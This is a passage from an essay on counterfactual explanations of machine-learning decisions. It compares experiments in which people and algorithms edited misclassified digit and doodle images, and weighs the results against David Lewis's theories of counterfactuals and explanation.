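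People also tend to improve things rather than make them worse. In an unpublished experiment that Kahneman and Miller report, D. Read taught people a simple card game, showed them both players' hands and asked them to change one card to change the result. A significant majority strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one, even though strong hands are the exceptional ones. The wording of the request also mattered. When asked to complete "A would have won if", most people changed A's cards, though changing B's would have worked just as well.

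Kahneman and Miller connect these findings to closeness, and cite Lewis's book as an engaging treatment of the idea that some alternatives are closer to reality than others. They suggest that a possibility seems close if we can reach it by changing mutable features, the ones people can easily imagine being different. The size of the change still matters when the feature is the same. In one scenario, two men arrive at the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his left only five minutes ago. Of the people asked, 96 percent thought the second man would be more upset, because he needs to imagine making up only five minutes.

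The contrast class in an explanation is often a category, and categories bring typical members to mind. The word "bird" evokes robins and sparrows more strongly than ostriches or chickens. Psychologists call a typical or central member of a category a prototype. A prototype need not be the most common member. For example, people judge zero-calorie foods to be highly typical of "things to eat on a diet", although dieters mostly eat other things. If somebody asks why a program did not label a picture "helicopter", we might therefore expect people to think of a typical helicopter rather than something that only just counts as one.

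The psychologist Ruth Byrne also noted that people who imagine how things could have been different tend to add something new rather than take something away. An experiment in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* fits her observation. Participants could draw on a picture or erase parts of it, and they drew more often.

### Correcting a program's mistakes

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues designed that experiment because hardly anyone had checked whether algorithms' explanations resemble the ones people give. Researchers had proposed over 100 methods for producing counterfactual explanations but had tested only about 7 percent on users.

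The researchers trained a neural network program to read handwritten digits. It correctly read 98.93 percent of 10,000 test images, and they picked 50 at random from the 107 it misread. They recruited 42 computer science students at University College Dublin. For each of the 50 images, students were told the program's answer and the correct one, for example that it had read a 5 as a 3, and had to edit the image "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5". Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes that would do this.

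Five more students took part in a pilot with 30 doodles from a collection for which people had 20 seconds to draw a common object. A second network, whose only categories were bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas, had misclassified the doodles.

Four algorithms had to explain the same mistakes:

- Min-Edit is the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed.
- CEM-PN also looks for a small change, but it penalizes images that do not resemble the training data.
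- VLK adds a pull toward a prototype of the desired category, which it calculates by averaging the five nearest examples in a network's internal representation.
- Revise does not alter pixels directly. It starts from the internal representation of an image generator and takes small steps there until the label changes.

The students produced 2,250 edited images. To compare people with algorithms, Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' versions of each image into one.

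Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK all changed the digits significantly less than people did, whether the researchers added up the changes to all the pixels or measured straight-line distance. Even the students who had to make the smallest possible changes edited more than these algorithms. Revise made a larger total change than people did, but its straight-line distance was about the same.

The next question was how typical the new images were of the right category. The table gives three of the measures for the digits, and higher is better on each.

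| | Network's confidence | Density of similar images | Value as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.04 | 42.72 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.04 | 43.17 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.08 | 49.25 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.32 | 45.76 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.06 | 50.05 |

To measure confidence, the researchers switched off random parts of the network, recorded the probability it assigned to the label, and repeated this many times. The weakened network should still classify a clear 5 as a 5, but it may not do so for a borderline one. People's digits scored 0.94 on average, far higher than those of all four algorithms. For the doodles, people scored 0.71 and the algorithms between 0.16 and 0.34.

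The second column compares how densely ordinary images cluster around the new image with how densely they cluster around its ten nearest neighbors. People did better than Min-Edit on this measure, as Delaney and colleagues emphasize, but worse than VLK and much worse than Revise. So the claim that human edits are the most typical does not hold on every measure.

For the last column, the researchers gave the 50 edited digits to a very simple program that labels a new digit according to the most similar examples it has. They scored its accuracy as a percentage of the 75.57 percent that such a program reached with 50 prototypes. People's score of 50.05 means that the program labeled about 38 percent of new digits correctly with their images, compared with about 32 percent with Min-Edit's. People's images scored less than one point higher than VLK's for digits, but about ten points higher for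 doodles.

Delaney and colleagues also measured closeness to prototypes directly. As prototypes, they chose a small set of training images that together represented each category well. They counted an edited image as similar to a prototype if training on either one would change the network's parameters in nearly the same direction. By this measure, people's images were closer to the prototypes than any algorithm's, for both digits and doodles.

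The doodles show most clearly what people changed. When the network labeled a doodle of a helicopter "mushroom", the students added rotor blades. The algorithms changed a few pixels in ways nobody would notice, except for Revise, which found no answer. When the network labeled an unfinished pizza "mushroom", the students drew the missing parts.

### The contrast class and meaningful features

These results suggest that people choose an edit partly by how well the result fits the contrast class. Min-Edit can stop as soon as the label changes, so it may leave an image that the network barely classifies as a 5. People went well past that point and made a good 5. The size of their edits seems to be a by-product of seeking a good fit, because Revise made changes at least as large but produced the images that the network classified with the least confidence.

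The results also suggest that people edit meaningful features, which are part of what they know about an object, such as a helicopter's rotor blades, rather than making a few pixels slightly darker. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes mostly from looking at the doodles. Delaney and colleagues did not measure concept edit distance, which would have counted how many features people changed.

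The two tendencies can lead to different edits. Suppose a doodle of a helicopter shows only a round body, and adding rotor blades would be enough to change the label. Someone who wants the smallest meaningful change would draw only the blades. Someone who wants a typical helicopter would also draw the tail and the landing skids. We can't tell from the actual example which of these the students were trying to do, because a rotor serves both purposes. The finished pizza looks more like an attempt to draw a typical case.

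In their conclusion, Delaney and colleagues say that, for Lewis, a counterfactual describes the closest possible world, with minimal differences from ours. They write that people do work out minimal differences, but in meaning rather than pixels, and with "an eye to the counterfactual world, rather than the current one". Their data support the claim about the counterfactual world well. But they did not test whether people's edits changed meaning minimally, and the prototypes give some reason to doubt it.

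### What the drawing task measured

The students were told to help the program, not to explain its mistake to somebody. Someone helping a program read a 5 correctly has good reason to draw the clearest 5 they can, while someone showing a friend why the program saw a 3 might point to the one gap that a stroke had left open. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the students' extra drawing came from wanting to make sure the program read the digit correctly.

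The students had to guess how much of a change would be enough. Their editing tool had buttons to draw, erase and reset, and Delaney and colleagues mention no way to test an edit on the program. The language model that kept describing the largest possible house was in a similar position. So people may overshoot partly because they cannot see where the program's decision changes. The instruction to make the smallest possible change would not remove that uncertainty.

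The pictures were also special because the network had got them wrong. The student looking at the misread 5 knew that it was a 5, and its writer had probably meant to produce a more typical one. By contrast, explaining why a bank rightly refused an applicant with an income of 30 means turning the applicant into a different case, rather than a clearer example of the same one, and people might then stay closer to the original. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the task with images that the network had labeled correctly, for example by asking what would turn a real 3 into a 5.

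All the participants were computer science students at one university, so they were more likely than most people to know how such programs learn, and perhaps to know that clear examples help. The doodle pilot, which provides the most vivid evidence for meaningful features, had only five participants.

Averaging the drawings cannot exaggerate how far people moved from the original. Suppose one student completely darkens one pixel and another student does the same to a different pixel. Each drawing is at a straight-line distance of 1 from the original, but their average has two half-dark pixels and is only about 0.71 away. An average image is never further from the original than the drawings are on average. The averages for digits also included the drawings of students who had to change as little as possible. So the finding that people make larger edits than Min-Edit still holds.

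The finding about typicality is less certain. Averaging 42 drawings fades stray marks and keeps the strokes that most students drew. The average may therefore look more like a typical 5 than many of the individual drawings do, so its confidence of 0.94 does not mean that an ordinary student's drawing would have scored as high.

### Learning from the closest case

The counterfactuals people draw may differ from those that help them when somebody else supplies the explanation. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested what helps in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, using an online game called the Alien Zoo. Players started with a pack of ten aliens and had to find out what to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack then grew or shrank. After every second round, they saw what choices would have led to better results.

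One group saw the closest such choices, which the computer found with a search like that of Wachter and colleagues. The other group saw "plausible" ones, which had to come from the program's training data. The researchers expected the plausible examples to teach better because they would show players more of that data. They recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for inattention or careless answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

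Instead, the closest group had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly over the whole game, but they developed differently from round to round. Kuhl and colleagues describe that effect as relatively small and want larger studies to confirm it.

A small change might teach a player more about the game's hidden rule. The aliens thrived on plant 2, but only if they also got one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Suppose a player feeds them 2, 5, 3, 0 and 1 leaves of the five plants. Plant 2 does no good, because there is no plant 4 and too little of plant 5. The closest better choice might be 2, 5, 3, 1 and 1, which adds a single leaf of plant 4. The player can then tell that plant 4 made the difference, as in Mill's method of difference. If that combination was missing from the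 program's data, the player might see 3, 6, 3, 1 and 1 instead. This also works, but it changes three plants, so the player cannot tell which change mattered.

Citing Lewis, Kuhl and colleagues suggest that closer examples may have seemed more plausible to players in the psychological sense, since other research has found that people judge an imagined event more plausible the more it resembles what happened. They also suggest that a closer example may give players the motivating feeling that they just missed, like the man whose flight left five minutes ago, or that it may be easier to take in. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

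This experiment does not contradict the one with the digits. Everyone knows what a typical 5 looks like, but an Alien Zoo player has no idea what a typical good diet for an alien looks like. The plausible examples also only had to come from the program's data, which the researchers had sampled from all possible combinations of leaves, so they were not prototypes and could be as odd as any other diet. The game does show that a larger change to a more realistic case is not necessarily a better lesson, at least for beginners.

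Although the two groups differed in how well they played, they found the examples about equally helpful, and neither was significantly better at saying which plants mattered. Delaney and colleagues say the game produced no evidence that people could tell the two kinds of example apart. That is true of the ratings, but it leaves out the difference in performance.

There is some evidence that typical examples help people understand programs that classify familiar objects. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which 1,150 people drew objects such as avocados for a program to recognize. When the program failed, some participants saw other people's drawings of avocados, and others saw similar drawings from other categories, such as pears and potatoes. Seeing other avocados improved participants' understanding of the program and their view of what it could do, but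 seeing the other categories did not. Someone whose avocado wasn't recognized may want to know what the program would recognize as an avocado. However, the participants shown other categories could see several categories at once, which may have confused them.

### What people prefer and what they learn

Many researchers ask people which explanations they like, which doesn't measure how much people learn from them. In another set of experiments, volunteers used an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. When a driver had eaten, some volunteers read that he would have been over the limit on an empty stomach, and others read that he was under it because his stomach was full. Volunteers rated the counterfactuals as more helpful than the causal explanations, but both helped them predict the app's decisions equally well. Counterfactuals helped more when volunteers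 had to decide whether they themselves would drive. When the app gave wrong answers, people no longer preferred counterfactuals, and they learned no more from them than from causal explanations.

People may even learn something false from counterfactual explanations. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom on how to get a higher salary. Some of them learned that a program had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. Some also received explanations such as "If Tom had rented a penthouse apartment, the AI system would have predicted" a higher salary. Such an explanation could be true of the program, since people who rent penthouses tend to earn more. But the explanations made participants more likely to treat such features as causes of a high salary in the real world.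 In a second experiment, a reminder that such programs capture correlations, not necessarily causes, weakened the effect.

When an explanation uses meaningful features, people may mistake a change to the model's input for a change in the world. Nobody would expect to earn more by changing a pixel, but someone might expect to earn more by renting a penthouse because a model associates penthouses with high income. As with the loan applicant, "If the form had said so" and "If you had done so" are different counterfactuals.

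Later studies of preferences also find that people often do not want the closest case, but none of them repeats the drawing task, so they do not test its result directly. In a survey described in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024), online workers chose between explanations from different methods and preferred counterfactuals far from the original case, which they saw as giving a more detailed plan of action. The researchers call the survey exploratory and warn that it cannot replace tests in real applications. They also argue that the usual search assumes counterfactuals lie in a ball around the original case, and so produces examples that do not represent the real data well.

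Closeness does better in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025). In a pilot, 20 online workers preferred the closest explanation in 63.81 percent of cases, a majority, though the researchers present this as a weakness of distance as a measure. In a two-day study, 41 people then considered realistic credit applications, and the researchers used the results to model how a person weighs the changes in an explanation. The model predicted people's choices with 84.37 percent accuracy.

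The researchers suspected that people consider how much effort a change would take, which may not match a designer's idea of distance. The distance measure that Wachter and colleagues suggest does not account for whether a particular applicant could earn an extra 5,000 with a few weekend shifts or would need a new career. Two applicants with the same income and debt might therefore want different explanations of the same refusal.

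*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation for decisions such as refusing a loan, making a medical diagnosis or recommending a movie. One style told people what would have changed the decision, another compared them with someone who got the opposite result, and another listed all the causes. The styles that drew a contrast were not the most popular or the easiest to understand overall. Which style people valued depended on who they were and what the decision was about.

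*Comparables XAI* (2026) offers some support for meaningful features outside the drawing task, citing research showing that people understand a counterfactual better when it changes a category than when it changes a number. "If you had owned your home" should be easier to understand than "If your income had been 45,000", although both use features that mean something to the applicant. Adding a rotor changes a category, since a helicopter either has one or it doesn't.

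*Comparables XAI* also treats it as established that machine-generated counterfactuals differ from those people make. But counterfactuals are still usually judged by how small the change is. Kalyvas and colleagues, for example, rate a counterfactual as better when it preserves more of the original text. They deliberately do not reward a model for changing all the words that people had marked as evidence, because that would favor larger edits. By this standard, a student who completed the whole pizza would score lower for drawing more than was necessary.

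## Whether the findings count against Lewis

The students who corrected a program's misreadings drew clearer digits than they needed to. Delaney and colleagues set this finding beside Lewis's theory. They propose only that his minimal differences lie in meaning and not in pixels, but a reader could easily take the finding as a refutation. The argument would go like this:

1. Lewis holds that a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in the antecedent-worlds that differ least from ours.
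2. So a counterfactual that explains an outcome should describe the smallest change that reverses it.
3. People who construct such counterfactuals describe larger changes.
4. So Lewis's account does not fit explanations given to people.

The first premise is a fair summary of Lewis, and evidence can count against it. In the experiment with the two switches, and in McHugh and Klochowicz's test of reciprocity, researchers supplied the antecedents and asked what would have followed. Lewis's definition is meant to answer that question, so these results are a problem for him. They do not point to an obvious successor, because McHugh and Klochowicz report that their data also conflict with theories by Angelika Kratzer and Kit Fine, although a theory of McHugh's own fits them. In the drawing task, by contrast, the students knew which outcome they wanted and proposed an antecedent themselves with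 each drawing.

The argument goes wrong in moving from its first premise to its second. The first compares worlds in which one given antecedent is true, while the second compares different antecedents. Similarly, a rule for finding the shortest route to a given town does not determine which town to visit. To reach the second premise, we would have to add that the best explanation uses the antecedent whose closest worlds are closest to ours, which Lewis's definition does not imply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers developed similarity theories mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and at first were not trying to say when particular counterfactuals are true.

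### Lewis's theory of explanation

Lewis wrote about explanation separately, in *Causal Explanation*. An event's causal history consists of the event itself and everything it depends on, directly or through a chain of other events. To explain the event is to give somebody information about that history. An explainer can do this by naming a cause, tracing a chain of causes, saying that there was some cause of a certain kind without knowing which, or reporting that a cause was absent. For example, on Lewis's view, someone who is told that a collapsing star stopped shrinking because physics allows no denser state learns that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse.

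A partial explanation can therefore still be good. Lewis compares explanatory information to treasure from a shipwreck, scattered over the seabed. Nobody will ever find all of it, and how long a searcher should keep looking depends on how much they already have and how rich they want to be.

He lists seven ways in which an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory:

- The information is false.
- There is too little of it, or it leaves open possibilities that are too unlike one another.
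- The explainer had no good reason to believe it.
- The listener already knew it.
- It is not the sort of information the listener most wants.
- The listener has trouble taking it in or does not believe it.
- The listener began with a mistaken idea, and the explainer did not correct it.

The size of an imagined change is not on Lewis's list of standards. A small change may be easier to understand, and some listeners want to know how narrowly they missed an outcome, but in those cases the small change is better because it meets the listener's needs. Lewis thought the same standards applied to telling someone about Melbourne's rail and tram network, and he concluded, "There is no special subject: pragmatics of explanation."

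The questioner's interests also determine what an explainer should leave out. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979. If someone asks why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, a good answer is that Monash University invited him. It would be wrong to answer that he liked places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. That was one cause of his visit, but it would also have been a cause if he had visited any of the other places.

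The same test works for a handwritten 5 that a program reads as a 3. "Because the ink was dark enough to detect" fails, since dark ink would also have helped produce the answer "5". "Because the left upright stroke leaned over" passes if the lean helped produce the answer "3" and would not have helped produce "5". So Lewis's theory implies that an explanation should mention the upright stroke, but it doesn't specify how straight the stroke should be in a corrected drawing.

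Sometimes we can explain why an event happened but not why it happened rather than another. A radioactive atom's decay has a causal history, so Lewis thinks we can explain why it decayed. But if the timing was a matter of chance, nothing in that history would have been different had the atom decayed a day later, so we can't explain why it decayed today rather than tomorrow.

A defender of the second premise could reply that closeness is already part of this theory. To answer a contrastive question, Lewis compares the actual causal history with the one the alternative would have had, and that comparison relies on a counterfactual. However, he does not look for the smallest departure from what happened. By his own ranking, the closest world in which he goes to Oxford is probably one where a few neurons fire differently and he books the wrong trip, but he is plainly thinking of an ordinary visit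 with ordinary causes. This suggests that Lewis, much like the students, had in mind a normal case of the alternative when he explained something.

### One near case or a range of cases

Lewis's 2000 theory of causation is the one place where he does care how far an antecedent departs from the facts. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) quote it in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*. On this theory, one event influences another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant alterations" of the first would have brought alterations of the second, and chains of influence link causes to their effects. This passage supports the second premise better than the 1973 definition does. But the theory requires a range of changes rather than the smallest one, and it covers what makes something a cause, not which cause to mention.

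Hitchcock and Woodward think the range matters for explanation too. Their example is a plant whose height depends on how much water and fertilizer it receives. On Lewis's earlier theory, calling the watering a cause answers one question, whether the plant would have reached this height without it. With an equation that relates height to water and fertilizer, we can answer many more, such as how tall the plant would have been with a liter more water or half the fertilizer. They call an explanation deeper when it answers a wider range of these questions about the same plant.

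They do give nearby changes a special place. They say that a formula that fits the actual case and a few scattered others explains nothing, and resembles a broken watch that shows the right time twice a day. An explanatory relationship has to hold throughout some neighborhood of the actual values. The nearest successful case lies in or near such a neighborhood, but it is only a single point.

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, apply this approach to decisions by machines. In their example, a bank's program refuses a loan to Mr. Jones, who earns $32,000, and someone tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. He still doesn't know whether the program ignored every increase below $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. White and d'Avila Garcez argue that he needs an equation describing how the program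 treats cases close to his, and particular counterfactuals that the equation supports.

Their own method does this. In one example, a neural network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's record to "married" raises it to 0.57. The method's equation predicts 0.61, and the method reports the 0.04 difference so users can see how far to trust the equation. White and d'Avila Garcez admit that an accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank customer, who may only want to know which features mattered most.

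This is a reason to doubt the second premise whatever Lewis thought, since a statement of the smallest sufficient change can be true and easy to understand without being very informative. The same problem applies to the students' large edits. A perfect 5 shows that the program can recognize a 5, but not which of the differences from the original mattered.

### Which changes are large?

The third premise has good support for pixels, though only for people who were trying to help a program. But the argument also requires the changes to be large on Lewis's measure. His 1979 ranking of worlds gives little or no importance to approximate similarity in particular facts, such as the amount of ink on a page.

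Suppose the writer of the misread 5 could have drawn it differently. In one world, a small miracle in the writer's brain leads to a slightly straighter upright, and in another, a small miracle at the same moment leads to a perfect 5. Each world has only that one small miracle, and matches ours exactly until that moment and approximately afterwards. So the two worlds tie on Lewis's first three priorities, and the extra ink counts for little or nothing on the fourth.

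The timing of a change does matter. If the writer could have straightened the upright a second later than a perfect 5 would have had to begin, the straighter upright would be closer because the exact match would last a second longer. By the same rule, a large blot at the end of the drawing would be closer than a tiny dot at the beginning. No researcher has measured edits this way, and nobody should, but the rule means that edits that change many pixels are not evidence of large departures in Lewis's sense. The conclusion therefore does not follow even if we accept the second premise.

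### Four positions on one drawing

The findings still need an account, and there are at least four positions to choose from. To compare them, suppose that the misread drawing differs from a textbook 5 in three features. Its upright leans, its top bar curves, and its bowl is lopsided. The program would read each of these corrected versions as a 5:

| Drawing | What changes | Pixel change | Features corrected | Features still unlike a textbook 5 |
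|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | many pixels, too faintly to see | smallest | 0 | 3 |
| Upright | the upright | medium | 1 | 2 |
| Clear | the upright, the top bar and the bowl | largest | 3 | 0 |

One position keeps closeness but measures it in meaningful features. Of the positions here, it is the most similar to the one Delaney and colleagues state in their conclusion. It favors Upright, which corrects one feature, over Clear, which corrects three. As with the photographs, an invisible edit like Haze has a semantic distance of zero, so the position needs a separate rule to exclude it. Somebody also has to decide which features count. The position fits the rotor blades that students added to the helicopter better than the pizza they completed.

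This position starts from the actual drawing, so it keeps the centering of Lewis's ordering, but it is otherwise a different theory. Lewis uses miracles and exact match to rank the worlds where a given antecedent holds, whereas this position uses semantic distance to choose the antecedent. An advocate could defend it as an account of good explanations without claiming Lewis's authority.

We could measure from the contrast class, starting with a typical 5 and asking which candidate is nearest to it. The answer is Clear, which fits the finding that people's edits were closer to prototypes than the algorithms' edits were. But if only distance from the prototype matters, the actual drawing would not affect the correction. A 5 that the program misread as a 3 and a 5 that it misread as a 6 would be corrected in the same way, and neither writer would learn what was wrong with their own drawing.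 The students edited the drawing in front of them rather than replacing it with a stock 5. A measure that also counts distance from the actual drawing would be more realistic, but it requires a way to weigh the two distances against each other.

This position would clearly break with Lewis if it were a theory of when counterfactuals are true. Suppose the misread drawing ends in a curl at the bottom left, as 3s and 5s both do. In the worlds most like one with a textbook 5, a drawing with such a curl is a textbook 5, and the program reads it correctly. "If the drawing had ended in a curl, the program would have read it as a 5" would then be true, even though the drawing does end in a curl and the program read it as a 3. Lewis's requirement that every world be closest to itself prevents this result. Measuring from the contrast class doesn't have this consequence if it is only advice about which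 antecedent to offer, because we can still judge the resulting counterfactual from the actual world.

One option is to **replace closeness with typicality**, so that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the normal cases of its antecedent, even when those are not the closest. Dohrn discusses a version of this idea that comes from a debate about thought experiments. In one famous kind of story, somebody looks at a clock at 8:28 and believes that it is 8:28, but the clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. The belief is true and justified, but it seems not to be knowledge, so knowledge must be more than justified true belief.

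The story leaves room for odd versions. For example, the person may have known all along that the clock had stopped exactly 24 hours earlier, in which case they do know the time. Timothy Williamson therefore stated the lesson as a counterfactual, that if somebody were in this situation, they would have a justified true belief without knowledge. Odd versions in distant worlds don't make this false. But if someone is really in an odd version of the situation, the actual world is the closest one where the antecedent holds, and the counterfactual is false. Alexander Geddes proposed adding the word "normally", so that a real exception would no longer make the claim false.

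The misread digit is an odd version of a 5. The sentence "If this drawing were a 5, the program would read it as a 5" is false on Lewis's account, because the drawing is a 5 and the program did not read it as one. The sentence is true if only normal 5s count. I think most people who had just seen the mistake would reject it, and Dohrn's imagined classroom conversations also support Lewis here. In them, once a student points out that somebody in the room did know about the clock, the speaker can't simply repeat the original claim.

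Some counterfactuals seem to be about normal cases. "If a glass were dropped, it would shatter" sounds right even though many dropped glasses have landed safely on carpets. Dohrn compares this to a teacher outside a noisy classroom who says, "The children are quarreling." The remark is acceptable even if two children are reading, because the teacher needs to know only whether there is trouble. Similarly, a speaker can talk about the closest worlds and mean enough of them for the purpose at hand. Dohrn concedes that reading such sentences as general claims conflicts with centering. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, also allows exceptions, provided they are not too widespread.

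Dohrn rejects Geddes's use of "normally" for two reasons. First, people who use the clock story don't say "normally" or seem to have it in mind; they just fail to think of the odd versions. Second, it is unclear which law or norm would make one version normal, because a stopped clock that shows the right time is already an exception. The digit raises a similar difficulty, since a normal 5 could be one that is common in the program's training data or one that people regard as a good example.

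Typicality does worst with single events. Your friend was right that you would have won if you had bet on heads, because the coin landed heads, but facts about typical tosses don't support the claim. A theory of typical cases explains why people drew Clear, but it can't account for many ordinary counterfactuals about what would have happened on one occasion. It also gives up centering, so it is not Lewis's theory.

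We can get most of the benefit by putting typicality into the antecedent. "If this had been a clear 5, the program would have read it as a 5" rules out the odd cases explicitly, and Lewis's definition then gives the right result. Thomas Grundmann and Joachim Horvath similarly suggest expanding the description of the clock story, and others like it, until no odd version fits. Dohrn doubts that people silently expand stories in this way, but someone who redraws a digit has made the addition visibly.

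One position keeps Lewis's account of when counterfactuals are true and adds a theory of which ones are relevant. On this position, all three drawings give us true counterfactuals, and which one to offer depends on who is asking. An engineer who wants to know how easily the program goes wrong should see Haze. The writer should see Upright, which shows what to fix. A child who is learning to write needs Clear. This agrees with Lewis's view that an explanation can be correct and still be the wrong sort of information for the listener.

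Explaining the drawings by relevance has a drawback that the other positions do not. Lewis's list of seven defects is too general to predict a particular drawing, and "people draw whatever is relevant to them" would fit any result. A theory of relevance has to predict which change a given question calls for. Lipton's rule about citing a difference between the two cases is a start, and so is Hitchcock and Woodward's demand for a range of cases. The two measures of distance can also help, one for people who want to repair a particular case and the other for people who want to learn a category.

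The relevance view can at least be tested against typicality. If we keep the drawing and the program the same and change only the purpose of the question, people's edits should change if the relevance view is right, but stay much the same if people always aim at a normal case. The students told to make the smallest possible changes did make smaller ones, which slightly favors relevance, though they were following an instruction and not answering a different question.

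I think the fourth position is the best, because it is the only one that accounts for large edits without changing the truth of counterfactuals unrelated to explanation.

### "A clear 5" and "classed as a 5"

Part of the apparent conflict comes from running two antecedents together. "If this had been a clear 5" is about the drawing, and "If the program had classed this as a 5" is about the answer. Suppose the writer finished the drawing at 9:00 and the program gave its answer at 9:05. Two worlds matter:

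- In Pen, a small miracle shortly before 9:00 leads the writer to draw a clear 5. The program works as it actually does and answers "5".
- In Glitch, everything is as it was until 9:05. Then a small miracle changes a number in the computer's memory, and the program answers "5" to the same untidy drawing.

If the antecedent is that the drawing was a clear 5, Glitch is irrelevant, because the drawing there is unchanged. The closest worlds are like Pen, where the program reads a 5. If the antecedent is that the program classed the drawing as a 5, it is true in both Glitch and Pen. Each contains one small miracle, but Glitch is closer because it matches our world exactly for about five minutes longer. Kment's rule also makes Glitch closer, since the untidy drawing has the same causes there as in our world. So on Lewis's standard ordering, it is false that the drawing would have been clearer if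 the program had classed it as a 5.

Nobody wants Glitch as an explanation, and neither the students nor the algorithms searched for it. They all kept the program fixed and changed the image. Min-Edit therefore follows Lewis's account no more closely than the students did. The difference between its edits and theirs does not reflect a conflict between his account and human judgment, which removes most of the disagreement between the findings and Lewis.

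The rest depends on a less usual reading of the second antecedent. We can temporarily set aside Lewis's standard ordering and argue back from an event to its causes, as with Jim and Jack's quarrel. For example, someone might argue that the program does not malfunction, so if it had answered "5", the drawing would have been different.

On that ordering, Pen is closer than Glitch, but this doesn't tell us what the drawing would have looked like. If the drawing must change as little as possible, it would be Upright or even Haze. If we ask what would best explain the program's answering "5", it may well be Clear, since most of the drawings that such a program reads as 5s are ordinary 5s. Lewis's ranking does not settle which drawing is right, because he offered it only for the standard ordering. The students' drawings suggest that people would choose Clear. If they did, that would count against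 measuring closeness by the size of the change to the drawing, at least for reasoning from effects to causes.

The drawing task cannot show this, because nobody asked the students a counterfactual question. Researchers could find out by showing people the untidy 5, telling them the program was working properly, and asking what the drawing would have looked like if the program had answered "5".
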